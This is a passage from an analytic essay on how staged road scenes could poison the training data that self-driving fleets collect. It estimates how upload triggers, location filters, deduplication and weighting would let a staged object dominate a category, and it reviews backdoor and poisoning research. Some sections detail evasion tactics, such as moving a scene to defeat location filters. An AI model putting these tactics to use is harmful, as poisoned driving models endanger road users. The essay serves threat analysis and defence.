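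The newest work on selection concerns text. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies training examples to a language model developer that uses only the highest-scoring ones. The attacker keeps the harmful content fixed and changes the rest of each example to raise its score. This resembles staging road scenes more than most image attacks do, because the attacker can offer data but cannot put it directly into the training set. The study also considers attackers with different amounts of feedback, starting with one who sees every score in full.

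The same study measures whether selection concentrates poison (E above 1) or dilutes it (E below 1). With E defined as the poison's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool, ALA reached about 9 with entropy selection on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.9 for random selection. A carmaker could calculate the same ratio for any kind of scene it was worried about, without training a model, but it would need to know how common the scene was before selection. A car that deletes most of its recordings doesn't automatically provide that information.

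### From edited images to real scenes

In all four selection experiments, the attacker supplied digital examples that reached the collector's model unchanged. An outsider on a road can put out an object or a printed picture, but each car's cameras, position and image processing determine the final recording. This rules out some attacks. Müller and Böttinger calculated a separate change for every image, which isn't possible for a clip that no car has recorded yet. The stripes in Zhi and colleagues' images covered the whole frame, whereas a roadside object fills a small part of it. A strong enough pattern can survive being printed and photographed, but faint details are easily lost.

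Changes in viewpoint add to the problem. As a car approaches an object from 100 metres to 5 metres away, its camera records the object at sizes that differ by a factor of 20 and from changing angles. A car in the next lane, or a truck with a higher camera, would record a different view of the same object. With CIFAR-10, by contrast, the attacker knows exactly how each 32-by-32-pixel image will look to the classifier.

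Weather and light also change the score, so a scene that scores highly on a grey afternoon may score poorly in the morning sun. ALA makes noisier, blurrier and brighter copies of an image, measures the entropy of each and keeps the best of about a hundred. Rain, dusk and a dirty lens change a car's camera images in similar ways, but the attacker can't measure the results or choose among them.

Video could help the attacker. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, and under a rule that uses the highest frame score, only one of them has to pass. If each frame had an independent 1% chance, at least one would pass in about 95% of clips. Neighbouring frames look very similar, so the real figure would be much lower, but a clip would still be more likely to pass than a single frame. A rule that averages scores over the clip would remove most of this advantage. None of the four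 experiments tested either kind of rule on video.

Real scenes also have the advantage over edited images that they contain no edits to hide. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had to keep their noise faint so that labellers would not become suspicious, but a bicycle on a car rack can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. The attacker gets a completely genuine example but cannot control its score precisely. Nobody has measured this trade-off in practice.

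As of early December 2026, nobody has published an experiment on the whole fleet data loop or reported a real incident. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a staged scene would look like ordinary footage in a maker's database, and a maker that found one would have little reason to announce it.

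## How repeated uploads become a share of the training data

In the classifier experiments, each of the attacker's images entered the pool once. A staged scene left beside a road can enter it again each time a car passes. The attacker's share of the training data therefore depends on how many cars record the scene and how many of their clips the maker keeps.

The expected number of staged clips in the training set is a product:

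C = N × f × k × ℓ × u × r × d.

N is the number of passes by equipped cars, meaning suitable models whose owners have agreed to share data. The other factors are shares between 0 and 1. The upload trigger fires on a share f of the passes. Limits on individual cars leave a share k of the resulting clips, and location filters leave a share ℓ of those. A share u of the remaining clips reaches the maker, a share r of those passes review and labelling, and a share d of those is left after duplicates are removed.

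The maker can also train the model on some clips more often than on others. If each staged clip has the weight w, and all other clips have a combined weight of R, the staged scene's share of training is

S = wC / (wC + R).

Makers don't publish these values, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose someone leaves a shopping trolley on a pavement for 20 days. Each day 300 equipped cars pass it, and the trigger fires on 60% of passes, giving 300 × 20 × 0.6 = 3,600 clips. If the maker keeps them all and has 4,000 natural clips of trolleys, the staged scene makes up 47% of its trolley clips and 0.36% of a dataset of a million clips.

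Some factors change the number of clips but not the 47% share. In Karpathy's design for Tesla, cars compress images and send them in batches over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. If a tenth of the uploads failed, the maker would lose staged and natural clips alike. An outsider's share of the category falls only when a step removes staged clips at a higher rate than natural ones.

### Limits on each car and each place

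Karpathy suggests that a trigger could reduce duplicates by capturing data at most once every 30 minutes, and only after the car has driven for at least 20 minutes.

The 30-minute limit mostly removes repeats from a single pass. A car queueing beside the trolley might film hundreds of frames that score above the threshold, and the limit would reduce them to one capture. It would barely reduce the total of 3,600 clips, because that figure already assumes one clip per pass and the limit applies to each of the 300 cars separately.

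The minimum driving time excludes cars near the start of a trip. If a quarter of the cars reached the trolley within 20 minutes of setting off, 2,700 clips would remain, or 40% of the category. This assumes that the 4,000 natural clips had already been through the same filter.

Karpathy also describes a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring data from one location within the last 10 minutes. A 10-hour day contains 60 such periods, so the trolley could produce at most 60 clips a day and 1,200 in all, or 23% of the category. If cars arrived at random, no trigger would fire in about 5% of the periods, and the expected total would be about 1,140. If a maker instead kept only one clip per place per day, 20 clips would remain, or 0.5% of the category.

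Unlike the other factors, ℓ shrinks as traffic grows. Doubling the number of cars would double the number of clips if there were no location filter, but with the 10-minute filter it would raise the expected total only from 1,140 to just under 1,200.

The patent does not specify whether this filter acts per car or across the fleet. In Karpathy's description, the comparison comes just before the car transmits the data, which suggests that each car compares only its own scores. Few cars pass the same trolley twice in 10 minutes, so a per-car filter would keep almost all of the 3,600 clips. However, cars can send the score and location with the image, so a server could apply the rule to the whole fleet after upload. In the example, the clips' share would be 47% with a per-car filter and 23% with a fleet-wide one.

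### When several cars report the same place

Paragraphs 37 and 38 of the patent describe a rule that can increase uploads from one place. The server counts how many cars in an area have sent data because of the same trigger classifier. Once the count reaches a threshold (the patent's examples are 1, 3, 10 and 20 cars), the server can tell other cars to run that classifier when they are nearby. It can also tell any car within a set distance to upload its data even if the classifier's score is too low to trigger an upload.

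Karpathy's example is an obstruction on a motorway on-ramp. A classifier trained on a few hundred images may miss the object from some angles, and those views are useful for training the full driving network. Once several cars have detected the object, the maker has good reason to collect the views that the classifier would reject.

This rule could increase the number of clips uploaded from a staged scene. In the trolley example, the 60% firing rate might arise because two-thirds of the cars are running the trolley classifier and it recognises the trolley 90% of the time. At 18 uploads an hour, the count would reach a threshold of 10 cars in just over half an hour. If the server then had every nearby car run the classifier, uploads would rise from 180 to 270 a day, or to 300 if it also overrode the score threshold. With both changes, the trolley would produce nearly 6,000 clips over 20 days,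 or 60% of the category.

That figure assumes that the number of natural clips stays at 4,000. A natural trolley could set off the same escalation, but it would add few clips if a shop collected it within the hour. The rule produces more clips of scenes that stay in place longer, and an outsider can arrange for a staged scene to do so.

The override would also produce useless data, because a car can be within the set distance but on a parallel street or facing the wrong way. If 500 such cars a day uploaded an image, the maker would receive 10,000 images without a trolley over the 20 days. Reviewers would have to remove them and might notice the location while doing so.

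Karpathy has the server override the score threshold, but does not specify whether escalation also overrides the time and location conditions. If the maker still enforced the 10-minute filter across the fleet, escalation could not push the total above 1,200.

The table compares the outcomes, with the same invented traffic and no losses at later stages.

| Rule | Staged clips in 20 days | Share of trolley clips | Share of a million clips |
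|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3,600 | 47% | 0.36% |
| Escalation, no location filter | About 6,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| One clip per place per 10 minutes | At most 1,200 | 23% | 0.12% |
| One clip per place per day | 20 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

### Moving the scene

A location filter counts clips by place, so moving the same trolley to another street starts a new count and defeats the filter. The work this takes depends on the filter's period. Under the 10-minute filter, four equally busy places would produce more clips than one place with no filter. Under the daily filter, getting 3,600 clips would take 180 places a day for 20 days. At 20 minutes per move, that is 1,200 hours of work, whereas with no filter the trolley could stay on one pavement.

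Each move also gives residents, shopkeepers and the police another chance to see who is responsible. Anything else the outsider wants in the clips, such as a particular poster, has to move with the trolley. An object carried on a vehicle changes place without extra work, so a location filter offers little protection against scenes that use one.

Besides defeating the filter, using 50 streets gives the outsider's clips 50 different backgrounds, which makes them harder for software to recognise as duplicates.

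### Review and labelling

A real trolley should pass a review that only checks for trolleys, so r is probably close to 1. A clip that fails review can still enter the training set, because Karpathy allows reviewers to mark an image as a negative example. The coil of hose mistaken for a tyre might therefore be added with the correct label "not a tyre". In one version, cars upload images that score below −0.5 for use as negative examples.

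Labelling software can remove more. Mozley, a Wayve engineer who builds tools for finding useful clips in the company's recordings, described consensus labelling in *How to Unlock Insights and Enable Discovery within Petabytes of Autonomous Driving*, a talk that InfoQ posted in January 2026. Several models label the same scene, or one model labels it several times from differently worded prompts. Software then checks whether the labels agree, and it can drop labels with low confidence or send the frames to a person.

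A trolley in plain view would probably get the same label every time, but a van with people painted on its doors might not. The scenes most likely to set off a trigger for uncertainty or disagreement are therefore also the most likely to fail this check or attract a person's attention.

Other pipelines have no such check. The ZYT AI Team's *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a world model for testing driving software in simulation. The model is a network that generates video of how a road scene might continue. The team trained it on millions of clips from the same onboard logs that its production driving software uses. The cars' perception software labels road users and traffic lights without extra manual work. The team accepts that this software will miss some objects and report others that aren't there, and designs the model to tolerate such errors.

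The maker then adds the new clips to the existing data or replaces part of it with them; Karpathy allows either. Replacement could sharply raise the staged share. If the maker kept the trolley category at 4,000 clips and replaced older ones with the 3,600 staged clips, the staged clips would make up 90% of the category.

Makers also set some clips aside to test the retrained model. If a random tenth of the 7,600 trolley clips went into the test set, about 360 of those 760 clips would show the staged trolley. A model that had memorised one street corner would then appear good at recognising trolleys. Abbaspour and colleagues report a similar problem in public mapping datasets, where the same places appear in both the training and test data. This overlap inflates performance figures, and scores drop markedly when researchers split the data by location instead.

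### Removing duplicates

To find duplicates, software first turns each clip into a list of features, called an embedding. It then measures how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Comparing every pair in a million clips would take about 500 billion comparisons. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's data-curation software sorts the embeddings into clusters (1,000 in the example code), compares pairs only within each cluster, ranks the clips and identifies the duplicates. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, a million clips would need about 500 million comparisons. But clips in different clusters are never compared, so if the trolley at noon and the trolley at night landed in different clusters, both could be kept.

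NVIDIA's researchers also removed duplicates from their own driving data for *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), another world model. They compared the car's path and the visual features of each clip, then thinned out repetitive material such as straight motorway driving. Their main dataset for the later stages of training contains 1,142,285 clips, so the invented million-clip dataset is a realistic size.

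Mozley also groups clips by their embeddings. In her example, one cluster contains plain lane following, which engineers might cut down to balance the training data. Another contains images with glare or raindrops on the lens, which they may want to exclude.

How many trolley clips would survive depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a test for AI models that interpret driving images, counts two images as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.9, meaning the angle between their lists is less than 26 degrees. *BLUE* (2026), which trains a driving model that also uses language, requires at least 0.99, or an angle of at most about 8 degrees. If different cars' recordings of the trolley typically had a similarity of 0.95, the looser rule would count them as duplicates and the stricter one would keep them all.

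*BLUE* does not reduce each group of duplicates to a single frame. From a run of L nearly identical frames, it keeps

max(2, ⌈√L⌉),

which is the square root rounded up, or two if that is larger. A car waiting at a red light might produce 400 such frames, of which 20 would remain. Applied to 3,600 trolley clips, the same formula would leave 60, or 1.5% of the category. But *BLUE* compares only consecutive frames, so it would remove repeats from one waiting car and leave clips from different cars alone. A maker would have to extend the comparison across the fleet to get the lower figure.

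Some methods select training data without using the camera footage. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) selects for variety in the cars' trajectories, and cuts nuPlan, a public driving dataset, by about 40% with little loss of performance. If every car drives straight past the trolley at a steady speed, their trajectories look like ordinary driving, and the trolley's rarity would not make such a method more likely to keep the clips.

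Duplicate removal can easily outweigh all the smaller losses. Suppose that the minimum driving time leaves 80% of the 3,600 clips, 90% of those upload successfully, 95% pass review and 10% survive duplicate removal. Then

C = 3,600 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 246,

or about 6% of the category if 4,000 natural clips remain. Without duplicate removal, the same losses would leave about 2,460 clips, or 38%.

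### Balancing the collection

After removing duplicates, makers reduce the share of common kinds of driving in the data so that rare ones count for more. *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on another world model, gives the most detailed recent account. In its fleet's raw pool, 82.8% of clips were tagged "straight road", while curves, night, rain and pedestrian interactions each made up no more than a few percent. After removing clips with fog or glare on the lens, the model's developers had 1,862,128 left to balance.

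They gave each clip a rarity weight, which depends on the rarest tag it carries. If N is now the total number of clips and n the number with that tag, the weight is

√(N / n),

with n never counted as less than 50. They then removed clips in order, starting with the lowest weights, until the common tags no longer exceeded their caps. A clip whose only tag is "straight road" has a weight of about 1.1. If 4,000 clips had a "trolley" tag, each would weigh 21.6. Adding 3,600 staged clips would lower that to 15.7, which is still far above the clips that the process removes first. A staged scene would therefore be safe from this kind of trimming as long as its tag remained rare overall.

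The developers also divided the clips into 23,405 groups by city, vehicle and day, averaging about 80 clips each, so that trimming would first remove redundant clips from the same session. This works against a single car that films the same road all day, but it would do little against 300 cars that each film the trolley once, because their clips fall into different groups. Grouping the clips by location would allow trimming to catch these repeats.

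*ZYT-World* balances its data by weather, time of day, speed and manoeuvre, keeping rare conditions and thinning common ones. Clips of the trolley would be thinned like any others, and an outsider who staged the scene only in good weather would lose a larger share of them than is lost from the natural clips. Suppose that the maker kept one in ten clips of dry daytime driving and all other clips. If all the staged clips were dry and in daylight, 360 would remain. If half of the 4,000 natural clips were also of that kind, 2,200 would remain, and the staged share would fall from 47% to 14%.

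### Weighting and synthetic copies

A maker can also keep the clips and change how often the model trains on each. *FlowDrive* (2025) describes a planner trained on nuPlan, where a sample of a million scenarios might include 350,000 of a stationary car but only one of a car changing lanes behind another vehicle. It uses inverse-frequency weights, which are inversely proportional to the number of examples of each kind. Every kind of scene then gets the same total weight, so the single lane change counts as much as all 350,000 stationary examples together.

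In the trolley example, 20 equally weighted categories would each make up 5% of training. The staged clips, at 47% of their category, would make up 2.4% of all training, more than six times their 0.36% share of the dataset. The natural trolley clips would fall from 5% to 2.6%. Because weighting fixes the category's total, the staged clips displace natural ones, whereas without weighting they would only add to them.

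Training can further increase the weight of scenes that the fleet has already over-sampled. *CAPS* (2025) trains a planner more often on rare and difficult examples, and suggests using the same priorities to decide what to collect. If the fleet collected a kind of scene at ten times its natural rate and the maker trained on each of those clips five times as often as on others, that kind of scene would get about fifty times its natural weight, as long as it remained a small part of the training data.

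Other systems set the weights by testing the model. Dimlioglu and colleagues' method takes each new clip from whichever city is expected to improve the model most. It picked its first 250 clips mostly from Boston and Singapore. Most later clips came from Pittsburgh, and the method began selecting from Las Vegas only after about 2,500 selections, when the gains from the other three cities were running out. Under such a rule, identical scenes in Boston and Las Vegas would have very different chances of selection, for reasons that the people staging them could not know.

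Carmakers can also mix in artificial scenes. Researchers from Li Auto and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, keep all their real data and choose only which synthetic scenes to add. They sort driving scenes into clusters, test the planner on each and update the cluster's share of the data:

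w_k ← w_k exp(ηg_k) / Σⱼ w_j exp(ηg_j).

Here w_k is the current share of cluster k, g_k is the estimated benefit of giving it more data, and η sets the step size. If a cluster has a 20% share and its ηg_k is 0.5, while ηg_k is zero for every other cluster, its share rises to 29%. The system then adds enough synthetic scenes to bring the cluster from its number of real scenes up to its target.

Ruan and colleagues used a fixed set of real data from public benchmarks, not a stream of uploads. In a fleet, staged clips could take the place of synthetic scenes meant to add variety. For example, if a cluster had a target of 5,000 clips and contained 4,000 natural ones, the system would add 1,000 synthetic scenes. If the cluster also contained 3,600 staged clips, the system would add none.

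Synthetic data can also add clips of a scene when earlier filters have left only a few. In *M4World* (2026), developers used a few real clips to adapt a world model to a rare case, trucks carrying trees. They generated more clips with the model and added them to the training data for an object detector. The detector then found many more of the trucks and performed about as well as before on ordinary scenes.

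Even the 20 trolley clips left by a daily location filter could therefore become thousands if engineers chose them as the starting point. According to *M4World*, engineers usually define such rare cases one by one, each to fix a specific failure. Someone would probably look at the 20 clips first, then, and might notice that they all show the same trolley on the same pavement.

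## Whether over-sampled scenes change the retrained model

If nobody notices the trolley and all 3,600 clips of it reach the training set, the retrained model might handle trolleys better. It might also detect trolleys that aren't there, and brake for shadows that look vaguely like one. If a poster hung behind the trolley and drivers slowed as they passed, the model might learn to associate the poster with slowing down. The clips might also displace clips of other rare scenes, and the model would then handle those scenes worse.

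Researchers have measured the improvement on real driving data, but evidence for the harmful outcomes comes mostly from image classifiers and experiments with edited data.

### A few thousand clips can be enough

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied end-to-end driving models, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a planned path. They sorted 2 million recordings into 23 types of scene and picked two types their model handled badly. Then they retrained it with more recordings of those types, keeping the total at 2 million. The error in the table is the average gap between the planned path and the path the human driver took.

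| Scene type | Recordings of that type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a main highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |
| Changing lanes onto a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |

Adding 1,926 recordings of the highway scene, about 0.1% of the dataset, cut the error there by a quarter. Across all scenes, Zheng and colleagues found that the error is proportional to the dataset's size raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, cutting the overall error by a quarter would take about 4.5 times as much data, or 9 million recordings. The comparison is rough, since a scene the model handles badly has more room for improvement.

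A staged trolley could supply that many clips, but they would probably help less because they would all show the same trolley on the same pavement. Zheng and colleagues used recordings from many cities and road conditions.

Extra data improves a model much less on common kinds of driving. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple planner on up to 8,192 hours of driving, nearly 92% of it plain lane keeping. They estimated that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take about 273,000. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so the model was part of the limit. Staging ordinary lane keeping would barely change the retrained model.

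Models also combine what they learn from different scenes. Zheng and colleagues removed the recordings of cars steering around an obstacle on a highway and trained a model on the rest. When trained on 2 million recordings, the model did better in the missing scene than in similar scenes it had trained on, apparently because it had separately learned to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed. Staged clips could therefore also change how a model drives in related scenes. But ordinary data may already have taught the model most of what the staged clips contain.

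A smaller path error does not guarantee safer driving. When Naumann and colleagues let their models steer a simulated car on highways, the average distance between failures levelled off at about 1 km once the training set reached 256 hours, although the path error kept falling. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues found closer agreement between path error and simulated driving results, so the mismatch may depend on the model and the simulator.

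### Expecting trolleys too often

Models also pick up how common things are, and this matters most when an image is unclear. Suppose that one in a thousand dark shapes at the kerb is a trolley about to roll into the road, and that the others are shadows. A particular blur is 20 times as likely to come from a trolley as from a shadow. The chance that it is a trolley is

P = (20 × 0.001) / (20 × 0.001 + 0.999) ≈ 0.02.

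If trolleys make up one in a hundred such shapes in the training data, a model that has learned those frequencies will estimate a 17% chance of a trolley. A car that brakes above 10% would now brake for this blur, and 98% of those stops would be for shadows. Clear views are much safer, because if an image is 100,000 times as likely to come from a trolley as from a shadow, the chance of a trolley is about 99% or higher with either set of frequencies.

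Upload triggers distort these frequencies even without staging, so a careful maker already has to correct for over-sampling, for instance by scaling the model's probabilities back down. Staging adds an error that the maker doesn't know about. In the trolley example, it multiplies the number of trolley clips by 1.9. That would raise the model's probability for the blur from 2% to about 4%, which is still too low to make the car brake.

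Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, saw models learn how often each class appeared in their training data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. When they left out some of the training images of one animal, the networks gave the other animal's label to more of the test images, including pictures of unrelated objects and random noise.

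Weights had a less lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton kept the numbers of images equal but made mistakes on one animal count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. This changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded and, for most weights, eventually disappeared. A network that can fit every training image perfectly doesn't have to misclassify one animal to get the other right, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that some common training techniques partly restore the effect.

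The weighting that could raise the trolley's share of training from 0.36% to 2.4% probably still affects a large driving model. Weights matter early in training, and Naumann and colleagues' schedule allows only two passes over their largest dataset, while Byrd and Lipton trained for up to 1,000 passes over their images.

Driving experiments weakly suggest that extra training scenes can make a planner too cautious. Ruan and colleagues report results for a planner trained with 147,000 extra synthetic scenes in which the car recovers from a bad position. In the simulated part of a hard test, its collision score improved from 79.4 to 88.9 out of 100, but its progress score fell from 83.8 to 77.3. A second planner trained with the same scenes improved on both scores, so the first planner's hesitation may have come from the planner as much as from the data.

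### When the driver's reaction is the label

If a reviewer labels a trolley as a trolley, the label is correct no matter how the trolley got there. End-to-end models often use the driver's path as the label instead. Naumann and colleagues' planner receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command, and it learns to plan a path close to the one the driver took over the next three seconds. Developers want models to pick up human behaviour, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists regional driving habits among the reasons for using real recordings.

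If someone provokes a driver into swerving or stopping, the model is trained to copy that reaction. This is often harmless, since stopping for a person in the road is the right thing to do. It becomes a problem when the model's inputs don't show why the driver reacted.

For example, a person might step out from behind a parked van and the driver brake half a second later. In a frame from just before the person appears, the road is empty, but the label, which is the driver's path for the next three seconds, already includes the stop. At 50 km/h, with full braking, that path ends 19 metres ahead instead of 42. Training on this frame teaches the model to stop on an empty road beside a parked van. At ten frames a second, about 25 frames from before the person appears would have some of the braking in their labels. For a planner that looks six seconds ahead, like Zheng and colleagues', the number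 would be about 55.

Genuine emergencies also produce such frames, but in many different places, so the model can learn little from them except to take care near parked vans. Frames from repeated staging would all have the same background.

How much of the drivers' reaction the model copies depends on the type of planner. Suppose that in otherwise identical recordings, 47% of drivers swerve by 1.5 metres and the rest drive straight. A planner that minimises the average squared error would swerve by 0.7 metres, which no driver did. One that minimises the average absolute error would drive straight, and would swerve by 1.5 metres only if more than half of the recordings showed a swerve. A diffusion planner, which generates a range of possible paths, would swerve about 47% of the time. In simulation, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found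 that diffusion planners kept improving with more data while single-path planners gained less and less, which gives makers a reason to adopt diffusion planners.

Makers can keep many provoked reactions out of the model. A reviewer can keep the object labels in a clip and reject the driver's path. Software can flag every hard stop without a detected cause, although this would also flag genuine stops for things the detector missed. Makers can also train the model on better paths than the recorded one, as Rivian and Waymo do.

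Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded for good results, can undo some of what the model has copied. Zheng and colleagues test their models with a score that weights safety and efficiency at 25% each, rule-following at 20%, and comfort and navigation at 15% each. If a similar score were used as the reward, a needless stop that cut efficiency from 1 to 0.2 and comfort from 1 to 0.5 would lower the reward by 0.275, and training would push the model away from stopping. The simulator has to contain the scene, though, because a model that stops only at a certain poster loses no reward if no simulated street has that poster.

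Naumann and colleagues suggest DAgger, a method that adds corrective examples for mistakes the model has made, such as drifting out of its lane. It too can correct only those that come up in testing.

### Learning from the wrong part of the picture

Zheng and colleagues attribute some of their model's poor rule-following to "causal confusion", in which a model copies an action but connects it to the wrong cause. A poster behind a staged trolley could cause this confusion if it predicted slowing as well as the trolley did. The model cannot learn which one matters from the 3,600 staged clips, which always show both, but it can from the 4,000 natural clips, where drivers slow down for trolleys with no poster behind them. If the poster also hangs on streets where nobody slows down, recordings from those streets are further evidence that it does not cause slowing.

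A false link is therefore most likely to survive if the poster appears nowhere else. It would also be hard to notice, because large networks can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at ordinary ones (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025).

Older experiments changed a model's behavior with surprisingly few examples, but they gave the attacker more power than a person at the roadside has. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 poisoned images to a classifier's training data in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The classifier then misclassified 74% of one group of similar pictures, with little change in its accuracy on the others. The attackers didn't know the model's weights or its exact training data, but their general method relies on wrong labels. The closest thing to a wrong label in a staged scene is a provoked stop with no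 visible cause. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that groups differ widely in how easily an attacker can poison them.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in an image classifier using only genuine, correctly labelled images. They chose which images the classifier received at each training step, so that the step had nearly the same effect as training on a poisoned image. The backdoor pattern worked 91% of the time when they had full access to the model, and 68% when they had none. So genuine images can teach a model something false, but these attackers controlled the order of training. Someone who stages a scene can make it more common, but cannot choose which clips the model trains on together.

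Researchers have also tried backdoor patterns made from real objects. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced such an attack for lane detection and tested it on large datasets and real vehicles. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a test with two kinds of traffic cone at four closed-road sites. The cones set off the backdoor 57% of the time across 100 pictures taken by day and night. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%.

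Real objects can therefore set off a backdoor from different positions and in different light. But the researchers didn't retrain the lane detector on real scenes with cones, so the test covers only the last step of an attack, after the poisoning has worked. A staged scene would also have to poison the detector. If labellers mark the lane lines correctly in clips of real cones, the detector should simply learn to find lanes beside cones.

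Some experiments with driving systems also poison a far larger share of the dataset than the trolley's 0.36%. In one set of tests, 10% to 40% of the data was poisoned for the driving agent that learned to respond to the movements of two other vehicles. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* considers poison rates of up to 40% for a classifier that learns from 3,000 examples to distinguish two kinds of three-dimensional object. The labels stayed correct, and the poison still affected the classifier's decisions after a generator produced new training examples from the altered ones.

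A wrong output may also have no effect on the car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which some successful attacks on a model never led to a driving failure, largely because they ignored physical limits such as how quickly a car can steer or brake.

### Taking places from other rare scenes

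If the 3,600 staged clips replaced other clips at random in a dataset of a million, every category would lose about 0.36% of its clips, and no test would detect the difference. The damage could be greater if the staged clips replaced only other rare scenes, for example because the maker's staff review a fixed number of unusual clips each month. Zheng and colleagues' results for the highway scene, applied in reverse, suggest that cutting the number of recordings from 1,485 to 643 would raise the error by a fifth.

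Dimlioglu and colleagues measured what happens when a selection rule fills the budget with unhelpful clips. Their planner started with 1,000 clips and scored 72.0 out of 100 for driving, a score that combines nine measures such as collisions and lane keeping. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4. Adding the 4,000 clips with the highest entropy raised it only to 73.5, and the first 250 of those had lowered it to 70.8. The planner trained on the high-entropy clips also made slightly less progress along its routes than it had at the start, which may be another sign of hesitation.

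Entropy selection did this badly without any staged scenes in the experiment, so staged scenes that only look confusing could take up much of a budget without improving the model. On a second dataset, which already concentrated on difficult driving, entropy selection trailed random selection by less than a point.

### What a second round changes

Retraining affects which clips the fleet collects next. Suppose the trolley stands on the pavement for two 20-day rounds, with a retraining in between, and two fleets with identical traffic record it. One fleet uses an uncertainty trigger that fires when entropy exceeds 1 bit, and the other uses a fixed rule for trolleys.

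In a typical view in the first round, the network gives the object a 0.50 probability of being a trolley, 0.30 a pram and 0.20 a bicycle, so the entropy is 1.49 bits. Both upload triggers fire on 60% of the 6,000 passes. After retraining, the network usually gives "trolley" a probability of 0.96, and the entropy drops to about 0.27 bits. The uncertainty trigger now fires on perhaps 3% of passes, when glare or a parked car spoils the view, while the fixed rule still fires on 60%.

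| | Uncertainty trigger | Fixed trolley rule |
|---|---|---|
| Staged clips, round 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Staged clips, round 2 | 180 | 3,600 |
| Total | 3,780 | 7,200 |
| Share of trolley clips after round 2 | 49% | 64% |

The shares are based on an assumed 4,000 natural clips from before the staging and leave out new ones. The uncertainty trigger has almost stopped collecting clips of the scene, but those from the first round remain in the dataset until the maker removes them.

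The benefit to the model shrinks with each round. In Zheng and colleagues' highway scene, quadrupling the recordings cut the error by a quarter, so the error scaled roughly as the number of recordings to the power −0.2. If trolleys followed the same curve, the first 3,600 clips would cut the error by 12% and the next 3,600 by a further 7%. Both figures are probably too high for clips of a single trolley. A false link between the poster and slowing has no similar reason to level off, because the second round doubles the number of clips that show both.

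A hard-braking trigger also keeps firing, because it depends on what the car does, not on how unfamiliar the scene is to the model. If a self-driving car had learned to brake hard at the poster, its own stops would fire the trigger, and a maker that trained the model to copy this driving without checking it could reinforce the mistake.

Shadow mode tends to correct such a mistake, because human drivers who carry on past the poster supply clips of correct behaviour. With 300 equipped cars a day, they could supply up to 6,000 clips in 20 days, more than the 3,600 that caused the mistake. But the correction works only while the poster is up. If the outsider took it down after the first round, no car would reveal the mistake, and it could stay in the model.

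Test results can also lower the priority of a scene that the model already handles well. In Ruan and colleagues' system, the priority of each synthetic scene includes the factor 1 − s, where s is the model's score on a comparable test scene. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.9, that factor falls to an eighth. From its second round, the system also starts each adjustment from the best-scoring mixture so far, so it does not build on a mixture that made the model worse. To get this protection against staging, a fleet would need to apply the same tests to its uploaded clips as well as to synthetic scenes.

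### Which aims remain plausible

The easiest aim is to make cars better at something. For example, a company that parked its cargo bikes along busy streets might get fleets to recognise them more reliably, and carmakers would have little reason to object. Wasting a carmaker's reviewing budget also looks feasible where fixed rules keep accepting the same scene, at least until someone checks where the uploads come from.

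Staged scenes could in principle make cars more cautious around a chosen object, but the effect would probably be small. Because it would appear mainly in unclear views, and a maker could reduce it by correcting the model's probabilities, a speed bump would be a better way for residents to slow cars on their street.

Teaching a car a wrong response to a hidden visual cue is much harder. Correctly labelled objects don't teach the wrong response, so the outsider would have to provoke dangerous reactions near the cue repeatedly. The copied reaction would then have to pass review, path ranking and simulated driving. The published experiments do not rule this out, but they show no practical way for an outsider to do it. Making the model worse at driving in general is even less plausible, because a staged scene makes up so little of the dataset.

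## Selection rules that give staged scenes less influence

The most direct defence against staged scenes would be a filter that rejects suspicious clips, but it could also reject useful ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes several ways to clean a training set, many of which assume that poisoned examples look different from ordinary ones. In a fleet, the clips that look different are often the ones the maker most needs, because its model has not yet learned to handle such scenes.

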